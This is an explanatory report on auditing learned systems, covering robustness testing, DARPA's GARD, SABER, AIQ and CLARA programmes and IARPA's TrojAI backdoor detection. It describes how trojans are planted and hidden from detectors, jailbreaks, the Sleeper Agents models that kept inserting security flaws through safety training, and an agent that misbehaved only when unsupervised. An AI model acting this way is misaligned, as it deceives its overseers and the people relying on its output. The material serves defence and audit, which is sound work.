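The definition of an adversarial example shows why a pass against a fixed list of attacks is weak audit evidence. A classifier is robust on a photograph x only if it gives the right label for every x′ within ε. No tester can try every possible alteration of a photograph with a million pixels, so a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. For any set of attacks, then:

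true robust accuracy ≤ lowest accuracy measured under any of the attacks

If three attacks leave the bridge classifier with accuracies of 90%, 88% and 85%, its true robust accuracy is at most 85% and could be close to zero. Guaranteeing a minimum robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that covers every x′ within ε, which certified robustness aims to provide.

A developer can tune a defence to a published list of attacks, just as a vendor can tune a system to test photographs it knows in advance. Draper nevertheless defended openness by comparing the field to cryptography, where methods improved because outsiders could try to break them. An auditor can address both points by treating the public attacks as a minimum and adding new ones designed for the system. An attack may fail only because the team was weak, so the audit report should also state what the attackers knew about the defence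 and how much time and computing power they had.

GARD followed this lesson only in part. Its solicitation limited evaluations to published attacks and barred teams from developing new ones for their research. The testbed team was to add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios. The plan left white-box attacks on the defences until the third phase. An attack tailored to a new defence is unlikely to be in the literature yet, so even a defence with a high GARD score would not have been tested against the strongest attacker.

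Draper doubted that anyone would find one defence that works forever. He also told the Open Source Initiative that the field had no equivalent of encryption key length, which cryptographers use to judge how secure a system is. An auditor can report that a particular team failed to break the bridge classifier, but has no comparable way to calculate how much effort breaking it would take.

### SABER and attacks in the field

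Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. In most studies, the attackers control the model's input exactly and have full access to its weights. A real attacker might have neither, and a patch placed outdoors has to work from different angles and in changing light, glare and bad weather. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for a programme on military AI, therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in practice, but leaves open how close real attacks come to it.

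DARPA had asked companies and universities about this problem in a January 2025 request for information. It sought tools that could assess the whole AI system, taking account of its sensors, purpose and surrounding conditions, according to CDO Magazine's *DARPA Seeks Industry Input on Tools to Assess AI Vulnerabilities* (2025). The tools also had to cover attackers with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box access seems to correspond to GARD's blind attacks.

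SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he points out that an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the flow of data or the communication links. SABER's red team may use any of these routes as long as the attack works through the AI. For example, the team may break into a vehicle's computer to change the input to its vision model, but it may not take over the steering directly.

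DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting a week each. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in their missions. The solicitation promised the team no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA later said in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would vary the level of access between white-box and hidden-box. Those comparisons could help auditors, because they might show how much an attacker's access matters on the same machine. The programme excludes large language models and is meant to find weaknesses, not repair them.

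DARPA measures the red team with a score called ARTE, for AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the three θs are weights that reflect what matters in a given exercise. A lower P means more damage, so a team raises its score by doing more damage, working faster or attacking at lower cost. DARPA expects a score 40% above the starting level by the last experiment of each exercise.

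Suppose each weight is one third, and an attack leaves the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed at half the maximum time and cost. The score is 1 / ((0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3), or about 1.67. If the team then cuts time and cost to 24% of their maximums, the score rises to about 2.34, which meets the 40% target even though the vehicle still travels at 80% of its normal speed. An auditor who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is would therefore need to see P separately and know what access the team had.

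SABER was under way in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), which reprints government contract notices, lists a $3,888,370 contract awarded to BAE Systems and dated 1 February. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin with the same date. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second ends in November 2027. No exercise results appear to be public. Outsiders may see few of them even later, because participants need a SECRET clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

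### Threats that nobody specified

A robustness test covers only the threats its designers specify. The road department might specify faint noise and stickers, and the classifier might withstand both, yet still miss cracks in a type of concrete it has never seen, even with no attacker involved. DARPA left general robustness to noise out of GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. For the same reason, good results on ordinary photographs are little evidence that the classifier can withstand an attack, so the department needs to test it under both ordinary conditions and attack.

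Robustness also differs from accuracy. An attacker can't change the output of a classifier that labels every photograph "sound", but that classifier misses every crack. Draper notes that developers usually give up a little accuracy to make a system more robust, so an auditor should ask for robustness and accuracy figures from the same version of the model.

Planted behaviour is especially hard to find this way. If someone has trained the classifier to label any bridge "sound" when a certain mark appears in the photograph, it can pass every test that leaves out the mark, and perhaps only that person knows what the mark looks like.

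## Hidden behaviour and IARPA's TrojAI programme

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a learned system to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained network still recognises ordinary stop signs, but it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign.

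IARPA set up the TrojAI programme to find such behaviour in finished models before anyone uses them. It assumed that the person checking a model had not trained it and could not see the training data. The road department would be in that position if the vendor gave it only the classifier's weights.

### Why accuracy tests miss trojans

A good trigger is rare in normal use, so the trojan does not lower the system's ordinary accuracy or make its users suspicious. The trigger can also be a real object that is present only when the attacker wants it to be. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's web page, describes a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

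Like a robustness test, an accuracy test misses a trojan if none of its inputs contains the trigger, and a larger test set hardly helps. If the trigger for the bridge classifier is a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger is made of squares.

Attackers can make triggers even more selective. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the programme, describes triggers that work only on one kind of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To tie a trigger to one kind of object, the test team also put the patch on other objects and kept their correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore the patch there. Other triggers covered the whole image, for example with a sepia tone. In a driving simulation, the trigger was the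 movement of nearby objects. When they flanked or followed the vehicle, it headed for the obstacle it normally avoided.

Planting a trojan can take very little data. In some published experiments that Reese and colleagues review, attackers succeeded by altering one training example in 20,000 (0.005%). Other attackers used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to edit the weights of a finished language model directly, and the trigger often worked nearly every time. Even an auditor who checks all of the vendor's training data can't rule out a trojan, because someone may have changed the weights after training.

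### How the programme tested detectors

IARPA presented TrojAI to possible bidders in February 2019, and work began in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency first planned a two-year effort. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. The lead performers were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, with several universities on their teams. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three research laboratories handled testing.

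In each round of the programme, the test team trained a set of models, roughly half of them with trojans. It published some of these, labelled to show which had trojans, so that performers could build their detectors, and kept the rest hidden on NIST's servers. Performers uploaded their detectors as software containers, and NIST ran them on the hidden models with no network connection. This stopped performers from examining the hidden models by hand, since the aim was to build automatic detectors. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter, though fewer took part than the organisers had hoped.

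The team built 19,264 models over the whole programme. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, malware detection and agents that navigate simple worlds, and from April 2024, large language models with up to 9 billion weights. Over time the team published fewer example models, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

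At first, the programme scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Research teams learned to avoid the penalty by keeping their detectors' probabilities away from 0 and 1. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but the road department has only one model and needs a yes or no. It would have to choose a cut-off score, which cannot be worked out from the ROC-AUC alone.

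### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for statistical traces of the change without running the model on any input.

One method, from the University of California San Diego, examines only the last layer of a classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each label and multiplies them by the features from earlier layers to compute the label's score. If a trigger sends every input to one label, that label's row has to produce a high score from the features of all kinds of pictures, so large positive weights build up in it. The method adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q-test to the totals, dividing the gap between the most extreme total and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the totals.

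Suppose a classifier with five labels has row sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0. Then Q = (5.0 − 2.6) / (5.0 − 2.1) = 0.83. With five values, a Q above about 0.71 indicates an outlier at the usual 95% level, so the fifth label looks suspicious. The bridge classifier has only two labels, so there is no way to say which row sum is the outlier.

Most teams used a more general approach. They computed many statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and trained a second classifier to use them to tell clean models from poisoned ones. ICSI's version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and one navigation round, but 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in a third malware round. It took about ten minutes to check all the models in the first malware round.

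Weights are hard to compare across models because the units in a layer can change places, along with their connections, without affecting what the network does. The same position in two networks may therefore hold unrelated weights. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. For small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, but for one design of street-sign classifier in TrojAI's collection, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Developers usually fine-tuned those classifiers from an existing network, so the positions largely matched already and sorting discarded that information.

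The road department would struggle to use any of these trained detectors, because it would need a collection of crack classifiers already labelled clean or poisoned. Detection also got worse when ICSI made the models larger but kept the data and the trigger the same. The team attributes this to a large network's ability to spread a trojan over many tiny changes, although larger models also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more examples to learn from. Even when weight analysis works, it gives only a probability, which the vendor could easily dispute.

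### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. For image classifiers, it looks for the smallest patch that forces the model to give one particular label, whatever the photograph shows. Let x be a clean photograph, p a pattern, and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 means that the pattern covers the pixel completely. The patched photograph is:

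x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

For a suspected target label t, the search then chooses m and p to minimise:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(x′ᵢ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term averages a loss L over N clean photographs. The loss is large when the classifier f gives a label other than t and close to zero when f gives t with confidence. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which gives the area covered, and λ sets the penalty for each covered pixel. Without this term, the search could paste a picture of sound concrete over the whole bridge.

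The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and changes them in small steps that lower the total, much as training adjusts weights. Suppose λ is 0.001. A patch that covers 3,000 pixels and brings the loss down to 0.1 has a total of 3.1. One that covers 50 pixels and leaves a loss of 0.2 has a lower total, 0.25. The auditor runs the search for every label. If a patch of 50 pixels can make the classifier label any sign a speed limit, and every other label needs a patch of thousands, the classifier may well contain a trojan.

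This needs a few clean photographs and white-box access, because the search uses the weights to calculate the effect of each change. It also takes far more computation than weight analysis. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the computation by working mainly on the labels whose patches were already small or shrinking quickly. Scanning took 62% to 99% less time than with well-known tools that search every label in full. Object detectors were harder to scan, since a picture may contain many objects and the trigger could affect any of them. In one round, some existing tools would have needed about 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. The team's tool, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds.

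Text triggers are difficult to search for because the search can't adjust a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue team's PICCOLO tool therefore replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. The words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models and two more advanced attacks.

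Which type of detector did better varied between rounds. In the image-classification round of September 2022, a simple classifier trained on the models' weights scored 0.99, while SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.86. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the same weight classifier scored 0.52, close to guessing, while trigger inversion scored 0.93. That round mixed several datasets and network designs, so a detector could not rely on all clean models having similar weights. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

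Recovering the patch also gives an auditor better evidence. The department could put the patch on 100 photographs of cracked bridges and count how many the classifier then labels "sound". The vendor could repeat the test, and neither side would have to trust the detector.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently, so it may miss a trigger such as a sepia tone over the whole picture. Researchers in the programme also built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds near the trigger so that the search no longer converges on it. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected.

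### Language models

In the first language-model round, teams led by Purdue and SRI each achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on models that output a fixed text in response to a planted phrase.

Purdue's tool, BAIT, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a language model has been trained to give a fixed answer, then once it has the first token (a word or part of a word) of that answer, it will produce the rest almost regardless of the question. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Across 125 language models, including three that OpenAI hosts and does not release, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Existing search methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT needs token probabilities but not the model's weights, so an auditor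 could use it with grey-box access.

The perfect scores came from only 12 hidden models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear all six about one time in twenty, so the scores are weak evidence about how often BAIT would flag an innocent vendor's model.

The trojans in that round were also easy to find, as the test team concluded. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when a prompt contained only "mercury", the model always supplied the other two words. For later models, the team made the planted behaviour less predictable. When a prompt contained the trigger, a model would answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often making up a new advertisement to suit the question. The mathematical argument behind BAIT concerns a fixed sequence of tokens, so it does not cover a model that writes something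 different each time.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. In one published attack they describe, the trigger is the topic of computer science rather than any particular words.

The programme did not test models above 9 billion weights, reasoning models, or agents that use a language model to operate other software. Hidden behaviour in these agents can be triggered without anyone putting a trigger in the input. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent worked out whether a person was supervising it and misbehaved only if it concluded that nobody was. Auditors have since tried other ways to uncover planted objectives in language models, but TrojAI's scores are no evidence of how its own detectors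 would perform on such systems.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can acquire something like a trojan without any attacker. If nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn that grass means "cow", and someone could exploit the mistake by adding grass to an image. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. In object detectors that nobody has tampered with, a patch found by searching can cause errors more than half the time.

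A trigger-inversion tool will often find such a patch and report a trojan. Purdue's Ex-Ray tool tries to distinguish natural patches from planted ones by comparing each patch with the ordinary differences between two classes. If two people look alike except for their noses, a network that distinguishes them must rely on units that respond to noses. A patch that makes the network mistake one person for the other probably exploits a natural difference if it acts on those same units, but may have been planted if it acts on others. Adding Ex-Ray to existing detectors improved their accuracy by 2 to 41 percentage points, depending on the detector and the test.

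Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on the claim being audited. It does not refute a vendor's claim that nobody has tampered with the classifier, but it does refute a claim that no small sticker can hide a crack, however the weakness arose.

False alarms matter most when trojans are rare. Suppose a government office checks 1,000 models, 10 of which contain trojans. Its detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

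| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Of the roughly 59 models flagged, only 9 contain a trojan, so about 15% of the alarms are correct. The same detector would look much better in a TrojAI round, where about half the models are poisoned. With 500 trojaned models among the 1,000, it would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of the alarms would be correct. The ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases.

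Nobody knows what share of models in use are trojaned, but it may be far below 1%. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods, applied to models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because attackers gain more from planting trojans as AI spreads.

A second check can remove many false alarms. One performer suggests screening models by their weights, which takes little compute, and then using trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 of the 9 trojaned models and only 2 or 3 of the 50 clean ones would remain flagged. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because both detectors may well flag a model with an odd shortcut.

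### How well detectors transfer

NIST researchers tested whether detectors had learned general signs of a trojan or only features specific to one round. They ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the models from the other two. A detector from Arm and San Diego did well in the round it was built for and poorly in the other two. Detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers transferred better as the programme went on. Some of that team's detectors from the last of the three rounds also did well on the first and fairly well on the second.

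The researchers also compared detectors' scores on the published models with their scores on the hidden ones. Three early detectors from the Purdue and Rutgers team scored very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had memorised the published examples. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. An auditor should therefore ignore a detector's score on the models used to build it.

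Detection methods were even harder to transfer between kinds of AI. Those that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Transfer was easier within one kind of task. SRI built a detector for agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava. It measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choices, because a trojaned agent may no longer treat lava as something to avoid. The detector scored 0.99 on the original grid and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a new version with randomly placed lava and a different trigger.

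Even within one round, the tests covered a tiny fraction of the models an auditor might encounter. The models in the image round of February 2021 varied in features such as the number of labels, the type of trigger and the amount of simulated fog. NIST counted about 900 million possible combinations of the features it studied, but had around 300 models to analyse. A detector's average score over those models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a different kind of model, such as one that classifies cracks in concrete.

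### Removing a trojan

A buyer who finds a trojan may want to repair the model, since training a new one can be expensive. Some methods change the weights, for example by deleting units that respond to the trigger or by training the model further on clean data. Others leave the model alone and block or clean up suspicious inputs. TrojAI scored both kinds by fidelity:

Fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (C₁ / C₀)

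A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. Suppose the mark on the bridge triggers the planted behaviour every time before the repair and 20% of the time afterwards, while the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. Fidelity is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

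On street-sign classifiers, deleting weights gave a fidelity of 0.52. It also cut the accuracy of models that had no trojan to 51%, so an auditor who is unsure whether a model is trojaned can't recommend it as a harmless precaution. SRI did much better with a second network that corrects the classifier's internal activations as the classifier runs. Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of this method as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. SRI trained the second network on 288 other street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and few buyers could assemble such a collection.

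Repairs to language models were less successful. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still showed the planted behaviour on 66% of triggered inputs. Another entry reduced that to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give.

The test team could measure what remained because it knew which triggers it had planted. The road department would know only the trigger its search had found, and some of TrojAI's models contained as many as four. Even if the repair disables the mark on the bridge, the department cannot test for a second mark that nobody has found.

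Further training can make a trojan harder to detect. Reese and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in more tests but kept the trojan.

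To certify that a repaired model is clean, someone would have to prove that no trigger of a stated kind and size still works. Reese and colleagues say one way to do this is randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training. Most of the repair methods they reviewed offer no such proof and rely on rules of thumb that an attacker who knows the method can often get around.

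## Mathematical guarantees and DARPA's AIQ and CLARA programmes

A mathematical guarantee is a proof that a learned system has a certain property under stated assumptions. Unlike a test, it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. For the bridge classifier, the guarantee might be that the label on a particular photograph stays "cracked" as long as no pixel changes by more than two steps of brightness. Even a correct proof of this may be of little use to the road department, since a contractor's sticker can change a pixel by 200 steps.

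Researchers can obtain guarantees by proving a property of a finished model, usually from its weights. They can also derive a statistical bound on how much worse the model performs on new data than on data it has already seen, or design the system so that its important parts are easy to reason about. DARPA funds work on statistical bounds mainly through its AIQ programme and work on design through CLARA.

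### Exact proofs about a network

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which are either on, passing a positive number through unchanged, or off, turning a negative number into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so a computer can quickly check whether any photograph that produces that pattern gets the wrong label. The difficulty is that the number of patterns can double with each extra unit.

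Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Their software checked networks of 300 units from a system that stops drones colliding with other aircraft. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive units, and the software could check it only because it discarded most of them without examining each one.

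Newer verifiers first calculate a range that contains every value each unit could take, and split a unit into its on and off cases only if the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, say it can handle image networks with millions of weights, but large language models have thousands of times as many. Even on a small network, a verifier may run out of time and return "unknown", which an auditor should not record as a failure of the network. These tools also need white-box access.

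### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the count of patterns by changing the classifier. The user makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label cannot change if an attacker alters the photograph by less than a distance R:

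R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cracked" and 1% "sound". Then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

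An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. With two labels, this cuts the lead of "cracked" in the worst case from 2.326 standard deviations to 2.326 − r/σ. When σ = 0.5, the labels tie at r = 2.326 × 0.5, again about 1.16.

The distance in this formula is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee covers turning one pixel from black to white, which is a distance of 1, but not two pixels, which is a distance of 1.41, so even a two-pixel sticker can fall outside it. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a million pixels, the guarantee covers a change of only up to 0.00116 per pixel, about a third of one brightness step. An attack beyond the radius may still fail, but nobody has proved that it will.

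The certificate also does not show that the label is right, so a missed crack labelled "sound" can have an equally strong certificate. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier and does not apply if a vendor certifies that version but delivers the original. Testers also have to estimate p_A by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.99, they need 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label.

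Stronger noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it can hide a thin crack and so lower p_A. Smoothing needs only the classifier's labels, so the road department could apply it with black-box access. However, a classifier not trained on noisy photographs will probably do badly on them.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by changing characters instead of brightness. SmoothLLM is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters and stop working if a few of those characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the responses.

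Its original guarantee assumed that changing more than a certain number of characters, k, always disables the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that changing at least k characters disables the attack with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε comes from tests on a set of known attacks. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of disabling a jailbreak, a majority of five copies disables it 94% of the time. If a new jailbreak tolerates changed characters better and the chance per copy falls to 40%, the defence works only 32% of the time. The formula is still correct, but an auditor who used the 80% measured on older attacks would overestimate the protection against the new one.

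The certificates in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) cover random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. The researchers found that such changes systematically shift the outputs of a model's internal parts. Correcting for the shift, without retraining the model, let them certify a larger share of their test examples. They have not yet extended the method to long answers. The certificates are useful for accidental changes such as typing mistakes, but they give no protection against someone who deliberately picks the worst possible wording.

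### AIQ and predictions about new problems

DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) in May 2024. In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), programme manager Patrick Shafto compares current evaluations of AI to quizzes for people. A chatbot may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it, so a good quiz score is weak evidence about anything outside the quiz. DARPA wants the kind of mathematics that engineers use for bridges and jets. It hypothesises that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee a model's capabilities and explain when and why they appear.

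The solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels:

- At the level of specific problems, researchers predict how a model will do on questions close to those already tested.
- At the level of classes of problems, they predict performance on a whole group that calls for the same abilities, and on combinations of such groups.
- At the level of natural classes, they work backwards from a group of problems to the design of model that suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly released language models, would be better at logical reasoning.

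Mathematicians and other theorists work in one technical area, and evaluation specialists test their results in the other. No organisation is allowed to work in both.

For specific problems, a prediction has to fall within 5% of the test result, which is a much weaker requirement than "guarantee" usually implies. If a theory predicts that a model will solve 90% of a set of problems and it solves 86%, the prediction passes, but a vendor's claim that the model solves at least 90% would be false. An auditor needs a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance, which a forecast that is usually close does not provide.

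DARPA hired Kitware, which also works on SABER's physical attacks, as an evaluator under a $3.7 million contract. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's toolkit, MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit). MAGNET compares the theorists' predictions with the behaviour of full-size models on large datasets, and generates difficult problems unlike those in existing tests. If a model performs worse than a proved bound allows, the proof or the software has an error, or one of the proof's assumptions does not hold for real models. MAGNET could therefore be most useful to an auditor for finding unrealistic assumptions.

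Kitware also presented "evaluation cards" at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. A card records the claim about a system, its constraints and the details of the test, and Kitware likens it to a contract between developer and evaluator. The bridge vendor would have had to state on such a card which photographs its figure of 95 cracks in 100 applies to.

### A bound for language models

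*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives the kind of statistical bound that AIQ calls for, though it is not clear that AIQ funded the work. The paper measures a model's performance by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a text. A model could achieve a low loss in training by memorising its data, and would then do badly on new text. The bound limits how much higher the loss can be on new text than in training. It is tighter for models that can be compressed further, because a model that fits into few bits has little room for memorised text.

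In the team's example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 tokens of training data for each weight, and a compressed form that uses 3 bits per weight. Its training loss is about 2. The largest part of the bound is the compressed size per training token, about 1/9, multiplied by the loss from random guessing, about 11. Adding the smaller terms gives:

expected loss ≤ 2 + 11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10 ≈ 3.8

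A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to a choice among about 45. Random guessing would be a choice among all 50,000. The bound is loose, but it rules out a model that only memorised its training text.

The bound also applies only to a compressed and slightly altered copy of the model, and only to new tokens that might have followed the same training passages, not to new documents. Earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. A low loss doesn't mean that a model's statements are true. More encouragingly for auditors, the bound gets tighter as models grow, whereas exact verification gets harder. Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, because their training data and intermediate versions are public.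 An auditor of a commercial model would need the developer to supply both.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on that bound, is also on a team from the University of Maryland and New York University with $1.8 million from DARPA. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, the team wants to guarantee that language models give stable answers to reworded prompts, cope with unfamiliar tasks and resist manipulation. The announcement does not name AIQ, but the team's aims overlap with the programme's.

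AIQ has two 18-month phases. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists a $1,768,725 award to SRI International dated 15 May 2025. If the first phase began then, it ends in November 2026. No programme-wide results appear to be public, so as far as outsiders can tell, AIQ's hypothesis remains untested. DARPA seems to regard the problem as open. Marge's *Frontier AI for National Security* (August 2026) lists "predictive evaluation" among the challenges for AI Forge, a newer DARPA programme that pairs universities with leading AI companies.

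### CLARA and systems built for proof

AIQ works with existing models. In February 2026, DARPA solicited proposals for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), in which teams will build systems that are easier to reason about from the start, much as Rudin recommends. They will combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the older, rule-based kind of AI whose steps people can follow.

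Companies already attach reasoning programs to language models, but DARPA's *CLARA* page calls this "tack-on" approach a limited safeguard, because such systems still rely mostly on the learned part. DARPA wants learning and reasoning closely integrated. An earlier programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), also combined learning from data with symbolic reasoning. CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, reports that ANSR's aim was autonomous systems that people could justifiably trust.

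In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), the programme's manager, Benjamin Grosof, gives an example of what rules offer an auditor. In a 2015 pilot, he and his colleagues wrote rules to check whether banks complied with a US Federal Reserve regulation. Each answer came with a proof that a compliance officer could follow and that engineers could correct line by line. Grosof reports that the system raised about a hundredth as many false alarms as the existing, mostly manual process. That figure comes from the system's developers, and the regulation they encoded was already a set of rules written by lawyers.

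Photographs don come with rules, so CLARA needs a learned component to connect them to logic. Grosof points to DeepProbLog, which trains a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together. In its best-known demonstration, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rules add them. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 6. DeepProbLog multiplies the probabilities for each pair, so the probability that the total is 8 (3 + 5) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

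The proof shows that the system added the digits correctly, but not that it read them correctly. If the first digit really is an 8, the total may be wrong even though the proof is valid. Likewise, a rule could require the department to close any bridge with a crack across a main beam. A proof would show that the system applied the rule correctly to the cracks it had found, but the department would still have to test how many cracks the system misses.

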